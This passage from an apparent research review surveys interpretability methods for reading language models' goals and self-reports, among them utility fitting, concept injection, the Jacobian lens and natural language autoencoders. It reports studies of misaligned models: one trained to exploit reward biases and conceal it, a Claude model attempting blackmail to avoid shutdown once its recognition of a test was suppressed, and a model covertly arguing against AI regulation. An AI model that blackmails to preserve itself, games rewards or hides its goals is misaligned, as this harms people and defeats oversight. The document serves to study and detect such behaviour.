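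Ruthenis replied that these goals can't be merged. The agent would work out how much of one it would give up for the other, then choose plans that maximise a weighted sum. Suppose that a diamond counts twice as much as an ice cream, so that

U = 2D + I

where D and I are the numbers of diamonds and ice creams. If ice creams cost $1 and diamonds cost $3, an agent with $4,000 would buy 4,000 ice creams, because each dollar spent on ice cream adds more to U.

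But the ice-cream shard might stop responding after 1,000 ice creams. The sum would then be

U = 2D + min(I, 1,000)

and the agent would buy 1,000 ice creams and 1,000 diamonds. An investigator who had only seen it spend less than $1,000 would have no evidence of the cap, since both formulas predict that it would buy nothing but ice cream.

With caps on both terms, the agent would eventually have all the diamonds and ice cream it wanted. Ruthenis suggests that it might then try to make reaching the caps more certain, or to stay at them for longer. Limiting how much an agent wants therefore doesn't necessarily limit how much effort it will make.

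### Turner's objections

The essay proposes that the agent add up the strengths of its unsatisfied goals and choose the plan that minimizes the expected total. Turner doubts that these strengths define a quantity to optimize. They may tend to rise as the world moves away from a target, but he sees no reason why they must always do so. He also thinks of utility more as a way to measure particular trade-offs, such as a chance to eat ice cream against a chance to make diamonds, than as something an agent tries to maximize everywhere.

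Ruthenis answers that the argument only requires shards to favour some states of the world over others. He accepts that an agent could settle for a plan that is good enough, but expects a very capable agent to find extremely good plans so easily that the difference between settling and seeking the best plan may disappear. That depends on how the agent searches. If it considers ordinary plans first, it may accept one long before it reaches an extremely good one.

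Turner also asks why shards would accept plans that override them, such as why a shard that values people would support a plan in which people die. Ruthenis replies that in advanced agents the planner's interpretation of the shards would have more power than the shards themselves. If the creature were almost certain that a forest had no predators, it would ignore its alarm at crunching noises. The planner could also exploit gaps in what a shard cares about. A shard that protected people but was indifferent to one kind of injury would not resist a plan that caused that injury.

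The forest example is convincing, but ignoring the alarm there does not conflict with the alarm's purpose. So the example gives little reason to think a planner would override a shard when doing so would defeat that shard's purpose.

More generally, Turner objects that the essay relies too heavily on what training would select for. Ruthenis says he tried to ask which small change would help at each stage, not which finished design would be best. But he also argues that an agent aiming directly at reward would do at least as well as any collection of heuristics, because it could create whatever heuristics it needed. He speculates that training moves towards something similar. Turner's objection still applies to this argument, because a design can be excellent even if no series of small improvements leads to it.

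### Value systematization

Richard Ngo describes a similar process in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare.

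Ngo presents this as a trade-off between simplicity and "conservatism", which means preserving existing values. Utilitarians give up a lot of conservatism for simplicity. Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people because they have larger networks and more data, so they have less need to simplify. Values can also become narrower. For example, an AI system that wants resources in general might come to want only money if money is the only resource it encounters in further training.

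Ngo allows that gradient descent may favour simpler values, or that a system may reason about which values would best unify the ones it has. In value compilation, the agent's planner merges the values while the system runs, although training may have made it tend to do so.

In the comments, Ruthenis calls Ngo's model "basically identical" to his own earlier one, but says he has since moved away from it. He asks why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W, even if W explains all three. He suggests that agents translate their values into more abstract terms to save effort. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob might support policies that help the whole economy, because planning at that scale is easier with a goal like "help people". An ideal agent would remember that this goal is only a means of helping Alice and Bob, but people sometimes forget, and their values drift.

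Ngo replies that broader concepts often change the narrower ones. Before Darwin, people had only a vague idea of what made an organism fit for its environment, and his theory changed what they meant by fitness. Similarly, someone with two moral rules may have no settled answer when the rules conflict, or may be unsure what counts as lying. A broader value can supply the answers. Ruthenis responds that people do choose in such cases, so we can model them as adding up two utilities. Ngo objects that the result would depend on precise weights that the rules don't specify.

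Ruthenis and Ngo therefore disagree about what an accurate statement of an agent's goals should contain. Ruthenis's later view is that it should list the original values and their weights, and that the broad goal is a convenient summary. Ngo thinks the broad goal may replace the original values. For example, someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian and start lying whenever it is useful, and the old list would then mispredict their behavior. Ngo describes his account as speculative, and neither side offers experiments on AI systems.

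### One utility function for a language model

Some researchers have looked for a single set of priorities by asking language models to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 models and required each model to answer "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times and presented every pair in both orders.

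They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ² that best fit the choices.

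Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Random choices would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

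Some of the fitted priorities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models. In GPT-4o and a smaller version, the utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them, or changed the option labels.

### Choices that depend on the question

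Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that letting GPT-4o answer "No preference" mattered much more. It gave that answer for every pair of countries, and a ranking of countries appeared when they removed the option. In a separate test with survey questions, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

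The two results for GPT-4o are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues found evidence that models express indifference by always choosing the same letter, which averages out when the options are presented in both orders. A consistent preference for one country is therefore unlikely to be just an artefact of forcing a choice, but it may work only as a tie-breaker. Someone who thinks two charities are equally deserving might always name the same one when pressed, and still divide a donation equally.

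The circumstances of a choice can also matter. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium option when the prompt suggested pleasure, for example by describing the purchase as a special treat, as when it suggested practical use. A utility function defined only over the options could not represent this difference. It would need to include the context, as a list of contextual goals does.

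### Preferences that do not motivate

A goal should also influence what a system does outside the questions used to identify it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven language models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

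| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" role, against "skilled" role | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could do better work when asked, so the first result was not due to a lack of room for improvement. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve their work. However, this tests only one role for preferences. A model might reliably choose an outcome it can bring about directly, but not write a better essay when promised that outcome in return. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models.

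Preferences fitted to more realistic decisions may transfer better. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied three games in which a player's interests can conflict with those of the group or the environment. They estimated how much weight a language model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated how far ahead it planned and how often it repeated its last move, to avoid mistaking short-sightedness for selfishness. Preferences measured with 15 standard tests did not consistently predict choices in the games, but estimates fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others.

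These fitted functions are summaries of choices, some more general than others. They can supply the priorities that a list of goals leaves out, at least for situations like those in which researchers measured them. To show that a fitted function describes a goal representation, researchers would need to find an internal state that passes the retargeting test. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities with probes, which is not enough on its own. They also trained one model directly on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, raising its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the model could have learned to answer the questions differently without acquiring a new goal.

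## What a language model can report about itself

Asking a language model what it tends to do is easier than fitting a function to thousands of its choices. Its answer counts as self-explication only if it depends on the procedural knowledge it describes. A model may instead reach a plausible or even correct answer by repeating a description from its training text or guessing what most people would prefer. To rule this out, researchers give a model a new habit or internal state and check whether its description of itself changes to match.

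### Describing a habit learned from examples

In "Tell me about yourself" (January 2025), Jan Betley and others trained language models on examples of a behaviour and then asked the models to describe it. In one experiment, the examples showed a preference for risk, such as choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. The examples never described the model as a risk-taker, but the trained models could report that they were risk-seeking.

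*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with open-weight models. The models were trained to make risky choices, to write insecure code, or to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a certain word without saying it itself. The table shows the percentage of answers that correctly reflected the training.

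| Trained behaviour | What the researchers asked about | Smallest adapter | Large adapter | One fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Preference for risk or safety | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | Security of the model's code | 85 | 82 | 87 |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | The word it wants to hear | 66 | 72 | 66 |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | The word it wants to hear | 56 | 68 | 61 |

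The smallest adapter changes the output of one layer from Wx to

(W + αBA)x

where x is the layer's input, W its original weights and α a constant. A is a single row of numbers and B a single column. Ax is therefore just one number, and the adapter can only add some multiple of B. For the last column of the table, the researchers removed the adapter and added one fixed vector to the activations instead.

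A fairly simple explanation of these results is that a direction related to risk could make the model more likely both to choose risky options and to use the word "risk" about itself, without the model examining its own choices. The effect was specific to each behaviour. With vectors from the risk experiment, the model answered questions about code correctly only 18% to 22% of the time, and it did even worse on questions about risk with vectors from the code experiment. Bozoukov and colleagues found no sign that the model has a general ability to inspect its new behaviours.

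### Reporting the weights behind a decision

"Take risks" is a very short rule. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report something more detailed. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each character, who always chose the option with the higher total

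ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

where oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, on a common scale, and ωᵢ is the weight of that attribute.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never stated the weights each character gave to the attributes. The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights behind them. These estimates correlated with the original weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

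| Stage of training | Correlation for GPT-4o | Correlation for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

These correlations compare the weights the models reported with the weights behind their choices. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and they could not look back at their choices, which they had made in other conversations. But a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, so many individual reports were far off. Even a correlation of 0.74 corresponds to only about 55%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

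Practice also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. Investigators mostly want to know about habits they did not create. If practice on known habits makes reports about unknown ones more accurate, investigators could train a model on questions whose answers they can check, then ask it about habits they have no other way to verify.

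Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Learning to make certain choices may also have taught the models to describe those choices correctly. The weights are also a rule describing the models' behaviour, which the researchers inferred from their choices. A model could report these weights accurately even if it never computes a weighted sum. Similarly, the schoolbook method gives the right answer to 36 + 59, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not use it.

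Other evidence suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data to predict it. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But a model could predict its answer by working it out and then reporting a property of it, such as its first letter, without knowing why it gives that answer.

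Reports about ordinary decisions can still be badly wrong. According to *Whose Alignment?* (2026), Claude gave an applicant's status as a foreign worker a "high" label in 56.8% of credit cases. But this attribute's share of the weights fitted to Claude's decisions was only 0.15, and it fell to 0.03 after an intervention that brought the decisions closer to an organisation's legitimate criteria. Claude exaggerated its use of the attribute, though people might expect a model to hide it.

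### Injecting a concept

Researchers can also change a model's activations directly, rather than train a new habit into it, and ask whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this "concept injection". In one example, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control text, and added the difference to the model's activations during a new conversation. Lindsey had explained in the prompt that a thought might be injected. The model said it noticed one and connected it with loudness or shouting.

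Lindsey requires four things of a report before calling it introspective:

1. It is accurate.
2. It depends on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report.
3. This dependence is internal. The model does not work out its state by reading what it has already written.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in this state before reporting it.

The fourth condition excludes cases like the following. Someone asks a model what it is thinking about and pushes its activations towards the word "love". The model begins with the ordinary words "I am thinking about", and the push then makes "love" the most likely next word. To make such cases less likely, Lindsey first asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The experiments did not test the fourth condition directly, and the answers to this question are only indirect evidence for it.

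Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. Other models that succeeded did so less often. Even in successful trials, the model added details it may have invented, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

In another experiment, the researchers wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model described the word as an accident. If they had also injected the concept of bread before the reply, the model described the word as intentional. It therefore seems to use its earlier activations when explaining what it did. But this second explanation was false, because the researchers had written the word, so a report can depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about what caused the behaviour.

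### The Jacobian lens

In an Anthropic project published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the internal states that a model could report if asked. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose an investigator slightly changes the activations at one position in a text. This changes the final layer's activations at that position and at later ones, and so changes which words the model is likely to produce. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. It records how much each number in the final layer changes for a tiny change in each number at the earlier layer. The researchers average these tables over many positions and 1,000 texts:

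J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's list at the same or a later position t′. In a single text, a state may lead to a word only because of the text's subject. Averaging removes this effect and leaves the state's general tendency to make the model produce the word.

To read an activation h_ℓ, the researchers compute

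softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W_U is the table that turns final activations into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of words. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for instance, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order as the calculation passed through the layers. Only 49 appeared in the answer.

Each token also has a "lens vector" at each layer, which is the direction that promotes the token. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so combining enough lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of positive multiples of only a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space is the sum of this kind closest to the activation.

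In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 lens vectors are typically active at a time in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Many of these vectors stand for near-synonyms or members of the same category, so they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any point.

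### A small part with a large effect

To test what the J-space does, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was at the top of the lens list. When they replaced the lens vector for soccer with an equal amount of the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

They then checked whether other representations of a concept worked as well. They recorded the model's activations when someone asked it about a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held 6% to 7% of the variation. After rescaling both parts to the same size, they used each to swap one concept for another. The new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with the outside part, compared with 88% for pure lens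 vectors. The 5% disappeared when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

The results for reasoning are more informative than those for reports, because it is not very surprising that a method designed to find states that affect words also finds states that affect reports. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without naming it. When the researchers swapped the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 90 similar questions, they also used probes to locate the unspoken step, and again separated the part inside the J-space from the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, while swapping the rest did so in 28%, or 6% when they blocked the route through the J-space.

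The same content can also serve several purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes four questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency. The researchers made the same swap from France to China each time, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each question, the swap should have changed at most one answer. In a larger set of 192 trials, such swaps succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

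By the working test of explicitness introduced earlier, "France" in the J-space is therefore quite explicit, although the model may never write it down.

### Knowledge that guides behaviour without a label

Some tasks use the same information in a different way. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language. To continue a text with regular line breaks, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. In a similar swap, they replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties.

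| Information | Task | Was it in the J-space? | Did the swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the passage | Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| Language of the passage | Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Language of the passage | Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Language of the passage | Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | No |
| Width of a line | State the number of characters | Yes | Yes |
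| Width of a line | Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |
| Width of a line | Continue with line breaks in the right places | Almost never | No |

After the swap from Spanish to French, the model labeled the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the J-space during all four language tasks, including the two that did not depend on it.

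Grammatical properties followed the same pattern as line width. When the researchers asked the model to predict the next word of a past-tense story, it chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared in the lens. "Past" did appear when they asked when the events took place. The model could also supply an adjective where the sentence required one without "adjective" entering the J-space.

A model's behaviour can therefore depend on knowledge that the model cannot report at the time. A question can sometimes make that knowledge reportable, which is a modest form of self-explication. For example, asking about the width of a line brings the character count into the J-space, where the model can report it or use it to find a first letter. But the count is a fact about the text ("46 characters"), not the rule the model follows when it breaks lines. These experiments give no evidence that the model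 can bring that rule into the J-space in the same way.

### What survives when the J-space is suppressed

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. They removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position in a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any word the model was about to produce, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning more than its output.

With the widest range of layers, performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, and deciding whether a sentence was grammatical. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. Scores fell below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries, translations, analogies, sonnets, simple ciphers, and trivia questions without answer options. Trivia relies on memory,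 so the difference between the tasks that suffered and those that didn't is not simply that one group needs reasoning and the other needs memory.

Mathematics problems were less affected when the model could write out its steps. The researchers suggest that writing puts the intermediate results on the page, so the model doesn't have to hold them in the J-space. If so, written reasoning may be most informative on problems too hard to solve without writing, and least informative about habits that need no intermediate steps.

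They describe tasks that don't need the J-space as "automatic". This is partly a definition, since they can't reliably predict which tasks will be automatic. It is also a problem for safety, because a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced for long enough could become as automatic as breaking lines and not show up in the lens.

### Signs of hidden goals

The lens can still reveal things that a model does not report. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of the model's replies, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without this training.

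An investigator who saw these words would know where to look, but would not yet know the model's goal. "Reward" and "bias" would fit a model that exploits biased rewards, one that avoids them, or one that was merely trained on a lot of text about them. The investigator would also have to find out that the model adds chocolate to recipes.

Removing words from the J-space sometimes shows that a rule holds only under certain conditions. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, and the lens output included words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The rule "Don't blackmail people" had fit every original run, but the model's behaviour depended partly on recognising the scenario as a test.

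The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, trying to change a model's behaviour by changing what it would say about that behaviour. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. In later tests, which didn't ask for reflection, the model was more honest about bugs that an agent had fabricated, and its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing the lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

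### Words are not yet statements

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It has one vector per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. Some of the lists make no sense to a reader. Like a list of sparse autoencoder features, the lens does not show how concepts are related, such as whether the model represents spiders as having eight legs. Methods that translate activations into full sentences, such as natural language autoencoders, can express such relations but may also state relations that the model does not represent.

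Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, who are outside Anthropic, assess the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues' title refers to a theory of consciousness, but they take no position on whether language models have experiences.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, contributed a partial replication on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the tests with several languages also replicated. The tests on poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because of errors in the experiment or because Qwen is less capable. For questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy,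 but the replication still does not independently support the spider result.

Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. He classes it with methods that find a network's variables rather than those that find its algorithms. In the arithmetic example, it shows that the model computes 21 and then 42, but not how the model adds 4 and 17.

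Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long question how unified the J-space is. They accept that some representations are available for both report and reasoning. But these might become available through many unrelated mechanisms, and the lens might group them together only because they can all influence later words. Part of the evidence for a single system is that a small set of attention heads seems to specialise in copying J-space content between positions. When Gurnee and colleagues switched these heads off, the model reported an injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, since the heads might carry only some of the content.

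Investigators can generalise further from a successful test if all reportable content passes through one system. In that case, showing that a model reports countries and animals accurately is some reason to trust its reports about its plans. If each kind of content has its own route, investigators will have to test reports about plans separately.

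## Translating activations into words with a second model

A second language model can describe an activation in whole sentences, where the Jacobian lens gives only a list of words.

### Why a list of features is not a statement

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h as a weighted sum of directions:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and aᵢ is how active that feature is. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so nearly all the aᵢ are zero for any one activation.

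This training doesn't name the features. As Šekrst and Geld explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a person or a language model later looks at the texts that activate a feature most and describes what they have in common. Researchers can test this label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. However, a label may pass this test because it describes something that only tends to appear alongside what the feature responds to.

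Correct labels can name a topic without revealing the model's attitude to it, as with "reward" and "bias" in the Jacobian lens. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to argue subtly against AI regulation. The labels of its most active features on 50 ordinary prompts included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", which did not show whether the model favored or opposed regulation. An AI agent investigating the model formed the right hypothesis from the list, but it had to question the model to confirm it.

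### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder symbol and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

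h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers have a comparable effect.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about hidden instructions in the studied model's prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks in which the oracle predicted the words just before or after the activations.

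The oracles were then tested on models that had been retrained to hide information. Twenty of these models hinted at a word without using it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. On models that followed secret coded instructions, the oracles scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The oracles had never received activations from a retrained model before these tests, so they had learned something more general than the answers to their training questions.

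One weakness of the method is that the oracle can invent an answer based on the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewording changed their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked why an assistant had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

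Other answers are too generic to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers had this problem. An oracle may also miss a concept that is present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words. If an oracle finds no sign of a hidden goal, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

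### How natural language autoencoders work

To use an oracle, investigators need to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, introduced a method in May 2026 that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the studied model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the reconstruction error

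L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is what the reconstructor would get by ignoring the text and always producing the average. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% as large as that.

Training has two stages:

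1. In the warm start, the two copies learn from examples. Without it, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read the beginnings of texts and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.
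2. In the joint stage, the verbaliser writes its own texts. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kinds of text that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same texts by ordinary gradient descent. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. For three Claude models, the final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

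### A plan to end on "rabbit"

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit many times. It also quoted a sentence, about a white jacket, that was not in the prompt.

To test whether the model was really planning to use the word, the researchers edited the text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break:

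Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The researchers describe the edit as successful roughly half the time. Some of the other lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment is good evidence that the activation influences how the line ends, but weaker evidence that the researchers gave the model a new plan. "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so even the successful edits spoiled the couplet and would not pass the retargeting test. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so changing the activation may have just made that word more likely.

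Another experiment avoids this last problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and shifted the activation accordingly. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not introduce the word "odd" or any number. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, however, and the experiment did not seem to work on the public version of the model.

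Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld object that the same intervention would also work if the activation represented the instructions in the prompt, or just a disposition to give a certain kind of answer.

### Why training does not make the text true

The training objective compares the original activations with the reconstructed ones and does not measure whether the text is accurate. If the verbaliser swapped the words "mouse" and "rabbit" and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the reconstructions would be just as good, but a human reader would think of the wrong animal. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no consistent relabelling of this kind changes any reconstruction score. A high score therefore does not guarantee that the text is accurate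 as a human would read it.

The warm start and the style penalty make a private code less likely. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. With both safeguards, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could paraphrase the texts, shuffle their points or translate them into French with only a small loss of accuracy. This suggests most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

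Plain falsehoods are a bigger problem. Šekrst and Geld point out that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the studied model's input text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbaliser called him Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. These wrong names still indicate that the passage gives someone's real name, and two of the surnames resemble the right one. These clues may well help the reconstructor, but the names would mislead anyone who wanted to know the real one.

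True information can also go unrewarded. In another example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The text "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right cancel out, so the reconstructor's expected squared error is 2 with or without the text.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" is rewarded because it identifies "right" as the source. On three open-weight models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

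### How often the texts are wrong

Lek and colleagues checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' texts were either unsupported by the studied model's input or contradicted by it. Some unsupported claims may describe the model's predictions of what came next, so they are not necessarily errors. The texts were also informative enough for another language model, using nothing else, to pick the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

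More training may not reduce false claims. In Anthropic's autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open-weight models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend several checks:

- Trust themes more than details. For a passage on Korean history, the text correctly mentioned records of the Joseon dynasty but named a specific source that was not there.
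- Look for claims that recur at several positions in the passage, since these are more often true.
- Delete a claim and see how much the reconstruction suffers. On average, deleting true claims does more damage, but the results for single claims are noisy.
- Confirm the finding by another method. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the verbaliser's texts mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers then found training examples with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language.

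The first three checks are based on claims about the passage, which researchers can verify. Researchers don't know how well these checks work for claims about the model's reasoning.

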